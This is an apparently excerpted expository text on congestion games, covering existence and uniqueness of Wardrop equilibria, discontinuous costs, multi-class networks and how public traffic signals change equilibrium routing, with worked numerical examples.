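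An equilibrium exists if there are finitely many options, demands are fixed, and the cost of each option varies continuously with the whole flow. Costs need not rise with load, and an option's cost need not be a sum over resources. A short proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a compact convex set into itself has a fixed point.

1. Given a flow y, subtract from the flow on each option that option's cost. The result is usually not feasible, so let T(y) be the feasible flow nearest to it.
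2. A mixture of two feasible flows is feasible, so the feasible set is convex as well as compact. The nearest feasible flow is then unique and moves continuously with the point from which one measures. Since costs are continuous, T is continuous.
3. By Brouwer's theorem, some flow y satisfies T(y) = y.
4. If w is the feasible flow nearest to a point v, then Σ (vₒ − wₒ)(zₒ − wₒ) ≤ 0 for every feasible z, because otherwise a small step from w towards z would come closer to v. At the fixed point w is y and v is y minus its costs, so the inequality reads Σ −cₒ(y)(zₒ − yₒ) ≤ 0. This is the variational inequality with both sides multiplied by −1.
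5. A flow that satisfies the variational inequality is a Wardrop equilibrium, as the previous section showed.

For the commuters, T changes the number on the direct road from x to x + (15 − 5x)/2, limited to between 0 and 4, so x = 3 is a fixed point. Applying T repeatedly from x = 4 does not reach it, because the values alternate between 4 and 1.5. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not give a way to find it.

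A game with cars and lorries can have an equilibrium but no potential. Suppose 1,000 cars and 1,000 lorries choose between a narrow road and a wide one. The wide road always takes a car 15 minutes and a lorry 18. When u thousand cars and v thousand lorries use the narrow road, it takes a car 10 + 4u + 6v minutes and a lorry 15 + 2u + 4v. An extra lorry therefore delays each car three times as much as an extra car delays each lorry. If half the cars and half the lorries use the narrow road, a car takes 15 minutes and a lorry 18 on either road, so this is an equilibrium.

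To build a potential, we would add up the costs that vehicles meet as they enter the narrow road one after another. If all the cars enter before the lorries, the cars contribute 12 thousand minutes and the lorries 19 thousand, for a total of 31 thousand. If the lorries enter first, they contribute 17 thousand and the cars 18 thousand, for a total of 35 thousand. The total depends on the order, so no function of the flow has these costs as its rates of change. With only two roads, we can solve this problem by counting each lorry minute three times, which restores the symmetry and changes no lorry's choice. With three or more roads on which the ratio of the two effects differs, no such weighting works.

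Dafermos proved that an equilibrium exists with several classes of road user, assuming symmetry. Braess and Koch (1979) later proved existence without that assumption in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Asymmetrical Multiclass-User Transportation Networks*, and showed that the methods of convex minimisation do not apply.

### Agents who all have different costs

So far, agents have belonged to a finite number of groups, with the same costs for everyone in a group. Schmeidler's theorem removes this restriction. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020) reports that the theorem grew out of Schmeidler's part-time work for a team advising on transport in Tel Aviv and first appeared in a 1969 doctoral dissertation. The model case was commuters who choose a bridge or tunnel into a city each morning. In equilibrium, they must correctly guess what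 the others will do, which is plausible because daily traffic is regular.

In terms of costs, the assumptions are:

- the agents correspond to the points of the interval from 0 to 1, so no single agent has any weight;
- there are finitely many options;
- the cost of an option to an agent depends on the other agents only through the shares that choose each option, and it varies continuously with those shares;
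- for any two options and any shares, the set of agents who prefer one to the other has a definite size, which mathematicians express by calling the set measurable.

Under these assumptions, an equilibrium exists in which no agent randomises. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* contains a short proof for games in which crowding always lowers payoffs, but the proof needs only continuity.

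1. Take any shares y. Each agent has one or more best options given y. Let B(y) be the set of all shares that can result when every agent picks one of those best options.
2. If an option is best for an agent at a sequence of shares that converges, it is also best at the limit, because costs are continuous. It follows that B has a closed graph, which for a set-valued map plays the part of continuity.
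3. B(y) is convex. Suppose that two fifths of the agents are indifferent between the main road and the side road. They can all take the main road, all take the side road, or divide in any proportion, since a population of weightless agents can split at any point.
4. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to set-valued maps of this kind, gives shares y that belong to B(y). These shares result when every agent picks a best option given y, so they form an equilibrium.

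If the indifferent two fifths were a single convoy, all of it would have to take the same road, and step 3 would fail unless the convoy could randomise. The same difference arises when smugglers and customs officers choose between two bridges. The smugglers want the bridge with fewer officers, and the officers want the one with more smugglers. With one smuggler and one officer, one of them always wants to switch, so the only equilibrium is for both to toss a coin. With a continuum of each, half of the smugglers and half of the officers go to each bridge, without anyone randomising. The game has no potential under any weighting of the two groups, because officers at a bridge repel smugglers while smugglers attract officers.

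In an example where everyone differs, agent t dislikes the main road by an amount t between 0 and 1. When a share x of agents uses the main road, its cost to agent t is x + t, while the side road costs 2(1 − x). Agent t prefers the main road if t is below 2 − 3x. The share on the main road is then x = 2 − 3x, which gives x = 1/2. Agents with t below 1/2 take the main road, and only the agent at exactly 1/2 is indifferent.

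Schmeidler's theorem requires a finite list of options, so it does not cover, for instance, a choice among all possible departure times. Khan, Rath and Sun (1994), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, give counterexamples showing that the limits on the number of options cannot be relaxed in general. Rath (1992), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, proves existence for some infinite sets of options when an agent's payoff depends on the others only through their average choice.

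Lloyd Shapley raised a different objection in conversation with Schmeidler in the early 1970s. Some subsets of the interval have no definite size, so if agents choose freely, the share on a road may be undefined. Requiring the sets to be measurable avoids this, but it makes agents with nearby labels tend to choose alike, which is hard to reconcile with independent decisions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore assign a size to every set of agents, but these sizes no longer add up over infinitely many sets, and an equilibrium may then not exist.

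For an example with no exact equilibrium, suppose the agents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the size of a set is its long-run frequency, so that the even numbers have size 1/2 and any finite set has size zero. Option A costs y, the share of agents who choose it, and option B costs agent n the amount 1/n. If y is zero, every agent prefers A, so y would have to be 1. If y is positive, only the agents with n below 1/y prefer A, and because there are finitely many of them, y would have to be zero. Near-equilibria still exist, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove in general. If everyone chooses B, for example, only the first 99 agents could gain more than 0.01 by switching, and together they have size zero.

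The difficulty does not arise for flows over finitely many groups, because a flow records only how many agents take each option. Similarly, Andreu Mas-Colell's *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) restates the theorem using distributions instead of a list of who chooses what.

### Costs that jump

Real costs can be discontinuous, as when a toll rises in steps with traffic or a traffic light adds a sudden delay. *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (Klimm and Warode, 2018) also gives the examples of a road with a fixed capacity, whose cost becomes infinite when the load exceeds it, and a road that changes abruptly from free flow to congestion. Marginal costs, which are used to calculate the system optimum, can jump even where the costs themselves are continuous. For example, if a road costs x up to a load of 1 and 3x − 2 beyond it, its marginal cost jumps from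 2 to 4 at a load of 1.

A single jump in a cost function can rule out an equilibrium. For example, no equilibrium exists when road 1 costs 0 up to a load of 1/2 and 2 above it, road 2 always costs 1, and demand is 1.

| Load on road 1 | Cost of road 1 | Cost of road 2 | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Drivers on road 2 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Drivers on road 2 |
| Above 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Drivers on road 1 |

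No split satisfies Wardrop's condition. The potential still has a minimum at a load of 1/2, but it has a kink there. Moving traffic to road 1 from that point raises the potential at the rate 2 − 1 = 1, while the cost difference at the split itself is 0 − 1 = −1. The step that equates the rate of change with the difference in cost therefore fails.

With 100 drivers there is a Nash equilibrium, with 50 on each road. Road 1 costs nothing, but a driver who switched to it from road 2 would be the 51st there and would raise its cost to 2. In the continuum a single driver doesn't change the load, so Wardrop's condition compares the cost of road 2 with the cost of road 1 before anyone switches.

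Several definitions put this effect back by letting agents count the cost after a small group has switched. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, compare three of them. Dafermos and Sparrow proposed in 1969 that no group of any size on a route should be able to gain by moving together. Dafermos weakened this in 1971 to groups that are sufficiently small. David Bernstein and Tony Smith, in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs* (1994), let the size of the group shrink to zero. Their condition is that, if option o is in use,

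cₒ(y) ≤ lim inf cₚ(y with ε moved from o to p) as ε → 0,

where lim inf is the lowest value that the cost approaches as the group shrinks. When costs are continuous, this is Wardrop's condition.

In the example, the split with 1/2 on each road now passes all three tests. Drivers on road 1 face a cost of 0 and have no reason to leave. Drivers on road 2 face a cost of 1, and any group of them that moved to road 1, however small, would face a cost of 2. But both roads are in use at different costs, which Wardrop's own condition rules out for agents with the same options.

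The three definitions agree here because costs never fall with load. On the platform they come apart, although its payoffs are continuous:

| Share who join | Bernstein and Smith | Dafermos | Dafermos and Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 1/4 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 3/4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

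If nobody has joined, a group gains by joining only if it contains more than a quarter of the population. If a quarter have already joined, any small group that follows gains a little, but the gain approaches zero as the group shrinks.

Even Bernstein and Smith's definition does not always restore an equilibrium. Suppose road 1 costs 0 at loads below 1/2 and 2 at a load of 1/2. At 1/2 its drivers want to leave, and at any lower load a small enough group from road 2 can switch to it at no cost. Bernstein and Smith therefore require costs to be lower semicontinuous, so that the cost at a jump is never above the values it approaches on either side, and they prove existence under fairly general further conditions. The original example satisfies this requirement but has no equilibrium in Wardrop's sense, so Correa and Stier-Moses's statement that Wardrop equilibria exist for lower semicontinuous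 costs is true only under a modified definition.

Another remedy lets the cost at the jump take any value between those on either side. Nesterov and de Palma (2003), in *Stationary Dynamic Solutions in Congested Transportation Networks*, assume that a road takes its minimum time below capacity and any longer time at capacity. Suppose road A takes 10 minutes and can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour, road B takes 15 minutes and can carry 3,000, and 4,000 vehicles set out every hour. At first everyone takes A, and a queue grows until A also takes 15 minutes. Then 2,000 vehicles an hour take each road, with about 167 waiting on A at any moment. If more than 5,000 an hour set out, no steady state exists. De Palma and Nesterov (1998), in *Optimization formulations and static equilibrium in congested transportation networks*, propose a "normal equilibrium" that covers traffic lights and travel times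 without an upper limit.

In the original example, this remedy also puts half the drivers on each road, but road 1 now costs 1, so the average cost is 1 instead of 1/2. Smoothing the jump gives the same average cost. If the cost of road 1 rises linearly from 0 at a load of 1/2 to 2 at a load of 1/2 + δ, the equilibrium load is 1/2 + δ/2 and every driver's cost is 1, however small δ is. The game with 100 drivers supports Bernstein and Smith's figure of 1/2. Which figure is right depends on whether one more driver causes the whole jump, as with a step toll, or only part of it, as with a queue that lengthens car by car.

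The difference matters when planners deliberately create jumps in cost. In Pigou's example, a limit of 1/2 on the narrow road makes its cost infinite above that load. Under Bernstein and Smith's definition, the equilibrium is then the system optimum. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that on parallel roads with affine costs, such limits always bring the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost below 4/3. For two roads, a refined version brings it down to about 1.19. They also prove that raising the costs continuously cannot improve the ratio. But if drivers can wait at the entrance to the narrow road, a queue will grow until that road costs as much as the wide one, and the whole saving disappears. The limit works only if drivers cannot queue, for instance because permits are issued in advance.

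## When the equilibrium is unique

If a commuter on the direct road swaps with one on the ring road who has the same costs, no journey time changes, so a game with many agents has many equilibria if one keeps track of who goes where. The more useful question is whether the flow on each option, the load on each resource and the cost of each option are unique. Flows determine loads and loads determine costs, so unique flows imply unique loads, and unique loads imply unique costs, but neither converse holds in general.

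Suppose the 4,000 commuters get a second ring road that also takes 25 minutes at any load. At equilibrium 3,000 of them still take the direct road, which then takes 25 minutes, but the other 1,000 can divide between the two ring roads in any proportion. The costs are the same in every equilibrium, but the loads on the ring roads differ.

### Costs and loads

Equilibrium costs are unique when the cost of each resource is the same for all its users, depends only on its own load and never falls as that load grows. Every equilibrium then minimises the potential P, the sum of the areas under the resources' cost functions, each taken from zero to that resource's load. Acemoglu and colleagues use this fact to prove uniqueness, essentially as follows.

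1. If a cost function never falls, each extra unit of load adds at least as much area as the one before, so the area is a convex function of the load. P is a sum of such areas, so it is convex too.
2. Take two equilibria. Both give P its lowest value, m. The flow halfway between them is feasible, and by convexity P is at most m there. Since P cannot be below m, it equals m.
3. On each resource, the area at the halfway load is at most the average of the areas at the two equilibrium loads. The totals are equal, so each resource must have equality.
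4. Equality means that the second half of the interval between the two loads adds exactly as much area as the first half. A cost function that never falls can do this only if it is constant over the whole interval, so the resource costs the same in both equilibria.

The cost of every option, the cost each group bears and the average cost are then also the same in all equilibria. If every cost function strictly increases, none can be constant between two different loads, so the loads are unique as well. In the example with two ring roads, the loads can differ between equilibria only because the cost functions are flat.

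### Flows

Loads can be unique when flows are not. Suppose a trip has two stages. Travellers choose between roads A and B to reach a bridge, and between roads C and D after it. Each road costs x at load x, and demand is 1. The only equilibrium loads are 1/2 on each road, and every trip costs 1. But the flows can be

| Route | Flow |
|---|---|
| A then C | t |
| A then D | 1/2 − t |
| B then C | 1/2 − t |
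| B then D | t |

for any t between 0 and 1/2. Each road carries 1/2 whatever t is, because t cancels when one adds up the two routes that share a road. An engineer who wants to know how many vehicles cross over from A to D at the bridge gets no answer from the equilibrium condition.

If every option has a resource that no other option uses, the load on that resource equals the flow on the option, so unique loads give unique flows. This condition holds for separate roads, beaches and clinics, but not for the four routes over the bridge, where every road is shared by at least two routes.

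### Options that improve with company

The proof fails if a cost decreases with load over some range. On the platform that Koessler and colleagues describe, staying away gives a payoff of 1, and joining gives min(4y, 4 − 4y) when a share y joins. Checking three cases shows that the only equilibria are at y = 0, 1/4 and 3/4.

- Nobody joins. Joining would pay 0, which is less than 1, so this is an equilibrium.
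- Everybody joins. Joining pays 0 and staying away would pay 1, so people leave and this is not an equilibrium.
- Some join and some stay away. The two payoffs must be equal. Below one half, 4y = 1 gives y = 1/4. Above one half, 4 − 4y = 1 gives y = 3/4.

The cost of joining falls until half the population has joined, so P is not convex and can have separate local minima at 0 and 3/4. All three equilibria still give everyone a payoff of 1, because staying away pays 1 and some people stay away in each equilibrium. Payoffs differ between equilibria if home becomes more pleasant as others leave it. If staying away pays 1 + y when a fraction y of the population joins, the equilibria are at y = 0, 1/3 and 3/5, with payoffs of 1, 4/3 and 1.6. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 3/5, but no individual can move the population there alone.

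### Groups with different costs on the same road

A lorry and a car on the same road may have different costs. If the costs of any two groups on a resource differ only by a constant, the game still has a convex potential, because each constant adds a term to P that is proportional to a flow. This condition covers drivers who differ in how much money they would pay to save a minute, provided that tolls are fixed. Dividing each driver's total cost by that amount changes no choice and leaves the travel time, which is the same for everyone, plus a constant that depends on the driver and the road, so costs are unique.

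If groups differ in how strongly congestion affects them, uniqueness can depend on whether costs strictly increase. Suppose half the traffic is cyclists, who take ten minutes on either the main road or the side road however busy it is. The other half is cars, which have a cost of x on the main road and 2x on the side road, where x is the share of all traffic, cars and cyclists, on that road. If the cyclists all take the main road, a third of the cars join them and every car has a cost of 2/3. If the cyclists all take the side road, all the cars take the main road at a cost of 1/2. The cyclists are indifferent between the roads, so both outcomes are equilibria.

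If every agent's costs strictly increase with load, the equilibrium loads on parallel roads are unique, even if no two agents have the same cost functions. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* contains a short proof. Suppose there are two equilibria, Monday's and Tuesday's, and call a road "busier" if its load is higher on Monday.

1. Take an agent who uses a busier road on Monday. That road cost the agent less on Tuesday, so the agent's cost on Tuesday, when the best road cost no more than this one, was lower than on Monday.
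2. On Tuesday this agent must also have used a busier road. A road that is not busier costs no more on Monday than on Tuesday. If the agent had used one on Tuesday, it would have offered a cost on Monday at least as low as Tuesday's.
3. So everyone who uses a busier road on Monday also used one on Tuesday, and the busier roads together carried at least as much traffic on Tuesday as on Monday. But each of them carries more on Monday. Hence there are no busier roads.
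4. The same argument with the days exchanged shows that no road has a higher load on Tuesday.

The proof relies on each agent having zero weight. With four players and four roads that are quick when one player uses them and very slow when two do, any assignment of one player to each road is an equilibrium, so players who prefer different roads can end up on ones they don't prefer, with no reason to switch alone. The equilibrium can again be unique if large players may divide their traffic among roads. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) proves this for a class of games that includes parallel roads, when each player's costs are smooth, convex and strictly increasing.

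### Networks that allow several equilibrium costs

On a network, part of a route can become busier while another part becomes quieter, so the argument for parallel roads does not carry over. An example from Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, has two pairs of roads in series, as in the trip over the bridge, and a fifth road that runs directly from origin to destination. Multiplying the loads and costs by seven gives 3,000 cars, 2,000 vans and 2,000 lorries, with costs in minutes and loads x in thousands of vehicles of any kind:

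| Road | Stage | Cars | Vans | Lorries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | closed | closed | x |
| 2 | First | 6 + 3x | 8x | closed |
| 3 | Second | 3x | closed | 8x |
| 4 | Second | closed | x | closed |
| 5 | Whole trip | 6x | 6x | 6x |

Each vehicle can take road 5 or one other route, which is roads 2 and 3 for cars, 2 and 4 for vans, and 1 and 3 for lorries. In one equilibrium the cars take road 5 and the vans and lorries take their other routes. Cars need 6 × 3 = 18 minutes, and vans and lorries need 8 × 2 + 2 = 18. No vehicle would save time by switching, because a car on its other route would need 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 minutes and a van or lorry on road 5 would also need 18.

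In another equilibrium, the cars take roads 2 and 3, and the vans and lorries take road 5. Cars need 6 + 9 + 9 = 24 minutes, and the others need 6 × 4 = 24. Again nobody gains by switching. Because the costs are straight lines and everyone is indifferent in both equilibria, every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium, with a common journey time from 18 to 24 minutes.

There can be two such equilibria even when every driver would lose by switching. This happens if 8.7x replaces 8x, 6.5x replaces 6x and 7.7 replaces the constant 6, which gives equilibrium times of about 19.5 and 26 minutes. Small changes to these costs cannot remove either equilibrium.

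In the example every driver prefers the same equilibrium, but on other networks drivers can disagree. In another case from Milchtaich, the three groups have costs of 3.41, 0.77 and 2.46 in one equilibrium and 3.08, 0.88 and 3.02 in the other, so the first group prefers the second equilibrium and the other two prefer the first. Such disagreement is inevitable when each route has a road that no other route uses.

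For a network with one origin and one destination, Milchtaich proves that each agent's cost is the same in all equilibria, for every choice of strictly increasing cost functions, if and only if the network is "nearly parallel" or consists of nearly parallel networks joined end to end. A single route is nearly parallel. Every other nearly parallel network consists of two separate routes from origin to destination, plus zero or more extra roads that all join the same two points on those routes.

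- If the points are the origin and the destination, the result is a set of parallel roads.
- If they lie on the same route, that route has a stretch with several alternatives.
- If they lie on different routes, the extra roads are cross-links, as in Braess's network. So a network can allow a new road to lengthen every journey and still have unique costs.

Two pairs of roads in series pass the test, since each pair is a parallel network. Adding the direct road makes the network fail. The resulting network is one of four that Milchtaich calls forbidden, and every network that fails the test contains at least one of them. Each has only five or six roads, so a real city's network will almost certainly contain one. Some cost functions would therefore produce several equilibrium costs in the city's network, but its actual cost functions may not.

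With several origins and destinations, the equilibrium may not be unique even on a triangle of roads. Suppose that one group travels from A to B, one from B to C and one from C to A, each of size 1, and that traffic in both directions shares the same roads. Each group can take its direct road or go round by the other two. When a road carries traffic x, using it costs 10x for the group whose direct road it is and 5 + x for the other groups. There are then at least two equilibria. In one, everyone travels directly, each road carries 1 and every trip costs 10, while going round would cost 12. In the other, everyone goes round, each road carries 2 and every trip costs 14, while the direct road would cost 20.

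*The uniqueness property for networks with several origin-destination pairs* (2012) identifies exactly which ring-shaped networks guarantee uniqueness. *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2015) shows that, for a finite number of players who can split their traffic, only graphs with no cycle of three or more roads guarantee it.

### Which group goes where

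Even where loads are unique, the mix of groups on each road may not be. Suppose half the traffic is cars and half is vans, and both face a cost of x on the main road and 2x on the side road, where x is the share of all traffic on that road. In equilibrium, the main road carries 2/3 of all traffic. Cars on the main road can make up anything from 1/6 to 1/2 of all traffic, with vans making up the rest of the 2/3.

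This freedom depends on a coincidence in the costs. If the side road costs vans 0.01 more, all the vans take the main road, and the cars divide so that the loads remain 2/3 and 1/3. Milchtaich proves that if a network's equilibrium costs are unique for every choice of cost functions, the flow of each group on each road is "generically" unique. With finitely many groups and continuous, strictly increasing costs, this means that an arbitrarily small change in the costs can make the group flows unique, and that they stay unique under any further change that is small enough. On any other network the result fails, because some games have two equilibria that survive every small change.

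For parallel options, *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* also limits how many groups can be indifferent between options, and applies the limit to animals that choose where to feed. Suppose ten species share four habitats, and food in each habitat becomes scarcer as more animals feed there. Generically, at most three species feed in more than one habitat. For each species that does, those habitats must be equally good, which imposes at least one equation on the four loads. The loads add up to a known total, so only three can vary independently, and more than three equations would have a solution only by coincidence.

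### Costs that interact across roads

When traffic on one road affects the cost of another, the equilibrium may not be unique even if costs rise with traffic. Suppose two streets cross at a junction, total demand is 1, and traffic on each street delays drivers on the other street more than drivers on its own. Let the costs be x₁ + 2x₂ on street 1 and x₂ + 2x₁ on street 2, where x₁ and x₂ are the traffic on each street. If everybody takes street 1, it costs 1 and street 2 costs 2, so nobody gains by switching. The same holds if everybody takes street 2. An even split, in which both streets cost 1.5, is a third equilibrium.

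Strict monotonicity rules this out. Write x and z for any two different sets of feasible loads, and let the cost cᵣ of road r depend on all the loads. The condition is

Σ [cᵣ(x) − cᵣ(z)] (xᵣ − zᵣ) > 0.

In words, when traffic moves, costs must on balance rise on the roads that gain traffic relative to those that lose it. If x and z were both equilibria, the variational inequality would hold at each of them:

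Σ cᵣ(x)(zᵣ − xᵣ) ≥ 0 and Σ cᵣ(z)(xᵣ − zᵣ) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives Σ [cᵣ(x) − cᵣ(z)] (xᵣ − zᵣ) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition, so the loads are unique. If each resource's cost depends only on its own load and strictly increases with it, every term in the sum is positive unless xᵣ = zᵣ, when it is zero, so the condition holds.

At the junction, moving an amount a from street 2 to street 1 lowers the cost of street 1 by a and raises the cost of street 2 by a, so the sum is −2a² and the condition fails. If traffic on each street delayed the other street half as much as its own, the sum would be a² and the even split would be the only equilibrium. If the two effects were equal, both streets would always cost 1 and any split would be an equilibrium.

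The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example, a narrow road takes cars 10 + 4u + 6v minutes and lorries 15 + 2u + 4v, where u is the load of cars and v the load of lorries. If u changes by a and v by b, the sum is 4(a + b)², which is zero when lorries replace cars one for one, so the condition fails. Counting each lorry minute three times, as before, changes the sum to 4a² + 12ab + 12b². This is positive for every nonzero change, so the equilibrium found earlier is the only one.

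### What a response to news means

The effect of a traffic report is the difference between the equilibrium before it and the equilibrium after it. This difference is well defined only if the quantity being compared has a single equilibrium value in each case. If costs are uncertain, drivers who hear the same report choose by expected costs. An average of nondecreasing cost functions is also nondecreasing, so when all drivers have the same costs and roads do not interact, all equilibria for a given set of probabilities have the same average journey cost. On parallel roads with strictly increasing costs, the loads also vary continuously with the costs, so a small change in the news changes the loads only slightly.

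When the equilibrium is not unique, a small change in costs can change travel times a lot. In the example with cars, vans and lorries, if the constant in the cars' cost of road 2 is 6.1 instead of 6, only the 18-minute equilibrium exists. If it is 5.9, only the other equilibrium exists, in which cars take 23.9 minutes and vans and lorries take 24. If car drivers believed the constant was 6.1 and then learned from a public report that it was 5.9, every journey would take about six minutes longer.

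A message can change behaviour even if it contains no information about costs. If everyone on the platform hears that tonight will be busy and expects the others to act on it, the share who join can rise from none to three quarters. The designer of a message must then decide which equilibrium to expect. In *Information Design in Large Anonymous Games*, Koessler and colleagues calculate the effect of a public message by assuming the designer's preferred equilibrium. In *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, Koessler and colleagues require messages to work in every equilibrium, and prove that such messages exist in congestion games whose costs never fall with load, if the designer's aim concerns only the total cost.

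A designer who cares about loads needs more than unique costs, because equilibria with the same costs can have different loads. Suppose that road a costs 0 normally and 1 after an accident, and road b always costs 1/3. If drivers think the probability of an accident is below 1/3, they all take a, and if they think it is above 1/3, they all take b. At exactly 1/3, every split is an equilibrium. The drivers' expected cost is 1/3 in all of these equilibria, but b can carry any share of the traffic, from none to all. This matters if b passes a school, for example, since a council might want to keep traffic away from it.

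## How a public signal about costs changes the equilibrium

Drivers rarely know every cost function when they set out. An accident may have closed a lane, or snow may have slowed one road more than another, and a traffic report gives drivers some information about these conditions. If they all hear the same report, the equilibrium theory for known costs still applies if we replace each cost function with its expected value given the report.

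*Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2018) gives an example with two roads between the same points. Let x be the share of drivers on a road, and read the costs as minutes. Road 1 takes 20 + x on a normal day and 20 + 3x after an accident. Road 2 always takes 20 + 2x. An accident happens on one day in five.

### State, signal and belief

The state is the unknown fact that fixes the true costs, here whether there has been an accident. The prior gives the probability of each state before any news, here 0.2 for an accident. A public signal is a message about the state that every agent receives. After hearing it, agents hold a belief, which is the set of probabilities they now assign to the states. Griesbach and colleagues set out the order of events:

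1. A sender, such as a navigation service, chooses a rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state, and tells everyone the rule.
2. Chance draws the state according to the prior.
3. The sender observes the state and sends a message according to the rule. All agents hear it.
4. All agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. All agents choose an option, and then bear the costs of the true state.

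By Bayes' rule, a driver's belief in a state after hearing a message is the probability that the state and the message occur together, divided by the total probability of the message. Suppose the service announces "delays" after every accident, and also on a quarter of normal days because it mistakes an ordinary queue for an accident. Accident days with this message have probability 0.2, and normal days with it have probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A driver who hears "delays" therefore puts the probability of an accident at 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. On all other days the service announces "clear", and drivers put the probability of an accident at 0.

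The same word can mean different things under different rules. If the service announced "delays" after every accident and at no other time, drivers who heard it would be certain of an accident. This is full disclosure, a signal that always reveals the state. If the service announced "delays" every day, drivers would still believe the probability of an accident was 0.2, which is no disclosure.

The beliefs average out to the prior under any rule. In the example, the belief is 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the prior. A sender who makes drivers more pessimistic on some days must make them more optimistic on others.

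### Why expected costs are enough

Suppose agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected cost, and share a belief that state s has probability q(s). Their equilibrium is the Wardrop equilibrium of a game without uncertainty in which each resource's cost function is its expected cost function under q.

1. Agents choose before they learn the state, and the message is the same for all of them. The load xᵣ on each resource r is therefore the same whichever state turns out to be true.
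2. An agent who takes option o expects to pay Σ q(s) × (the sum over the resources in o of their costs in state s). Adding up over states first gives the sum over the same resources of c̄ᵣ(xᵣ), where c̄ᵣ(x) = Σ q(s) cᵣ(x, s) is the expected cost of resource r at load x.
3. No agent can lower the expected cost by switching if and only if every option in use has the lowest total of these expected costs. This is Wardrop's condition for the cost functions c̄ᵣ.
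4. Averaging keeps the cost functions continuous and nondecreasing, so the earlier results on existence and unique equilibrium costs carry over. If each resource's cost strictly increases with load in at least one state that agents think possible, the loads are unique too.

The potential of the new game is the average of the potentials in each state, weighted by the belief. Wu and Amin (2019), in *Learning an Unknown Network State in Routing Games*, show that if costs rise at no less than some minimum rate, then on any network the loads vary continuously with the belief.

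The proof assumes that agents know how many of them will travel. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (2023) considers the case where costs are certain and demand is not. Drivers then weight each state by its demand as well as its probability when they calculate a road's expected cost, because a driver is more likely to be travelling on a busy day. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel on half of all days and 3,000 on the other half, and a road takes one minute per thousand drivers. If everybody uses it, the average over days is 2 minutes, but the average over trips is 2.5 because three quarters of trips take place on busy days. If a second road always takes 2.2 minutes, 12 per cent of drivers choose it, whereas using the average over days would wrongly give zero.

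### How much traffic moves

With two roads and straight-line costs, we can write down the response to news. Let demand be 1 and let x be the flow on road 1. Road 1 costs a₁x + b₁ and road 2 costs a₂(1 − x) + b₂, where the slopes and free-flow costs are expected values under the current belief. While both roads are in use their costs are equal, which gives

x = (a₂ + b₂ − b₁)/(a₁ + a₂).

The common cost is then (a₁a₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)/(a₁ + a₂). If news raises the expected free-flow cost of road 1 by D, then D/(a₁ + a₂) of the traffic moves to road 2 and everyone's cost rises by a₂D/(a₁ + a₂).

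Suppose road 1 takes 20 + 10x minutes and road 2 takes 20 + 15(1 − x), where x is the share of drivers on road 1. Then 60 per cent of drivers use road 1, and everyone's journey takes 26 minutes. A report that raises the expected time on road 1 by 5 minutes lowers its share to 40 per cent, and the expected time on both roads becomes 29 minutes. Drivers who stay on road 1 lose 5 minutes to the delay but gain back 2 because others have left, a net loss of 3. Drivers who were already on road 2 also lose 3 minutes, although the report was not about their road.

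How much a delay on one road lengthens journeys depends on how much the other road slows as drivers switch to it. For the commuters whose ring road takes 25 minutes at any load, a 5-minute delay on the direct road moves 1,000 drivers to the ring road, and every journey still takes 25 minutes. If the other road slows sharply as traffic increases, almost the whole delay remains. Only the expected delay matters, so a one-in-ten chance of a 40-minute delay moves as many drivers as a certain 4-minute delay.

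### The accident example

In the example from Wu and colleagues, the free-flow cost is always 20 and the accident changes the slope of road 1. If drivers believe there has been an accident with probability q, the expected slope is 1 + 2q. The response formula gives a flow of 2/(3 + 2q) on road 1. The average cost per driver as a function of the belief, or the cost curve, is

C(q) = 22 − 4/(3 + 2q).

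| Belief q | Flow on road 1 | Road 1 on a normal day (minutes) | Road 1 after an accident (minutes) | Road 2, and expected time on road 1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 20.67 | 22.00 | 20.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.588 | 20.59 | 21.76 | 20.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 20.50 | 21.50 | 21.00 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 20.40 | 21.20 | 21.20 |

Without a signal, drivers believe there is a 0.2 probability of an accident, and the two roads have the same expected travel time. Road 1 is 0.24 minutes quicker than road 2 on normal days and 0.94 minutes slower after an accident, but normal days are four times as common, so the differences cancel on average. Full disclosure lets traffic adjust to the state, so the share on road 1 rises to 0.667 on normal days and falls to 0.4 after an accident. Whether this improves the average travel time over all days depends on the shape of the cost curve.

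Only 19 per cent of drivers leave road 1 when they hear of an accident, because each expects others to leave too. If they all assumed the usual flows, they would expect 21.76 minutes on road 1 and 20.82 on road 2, so they would all take road 2. Road 2 would then take 22 minutes, while the empty road 1 would take 20.

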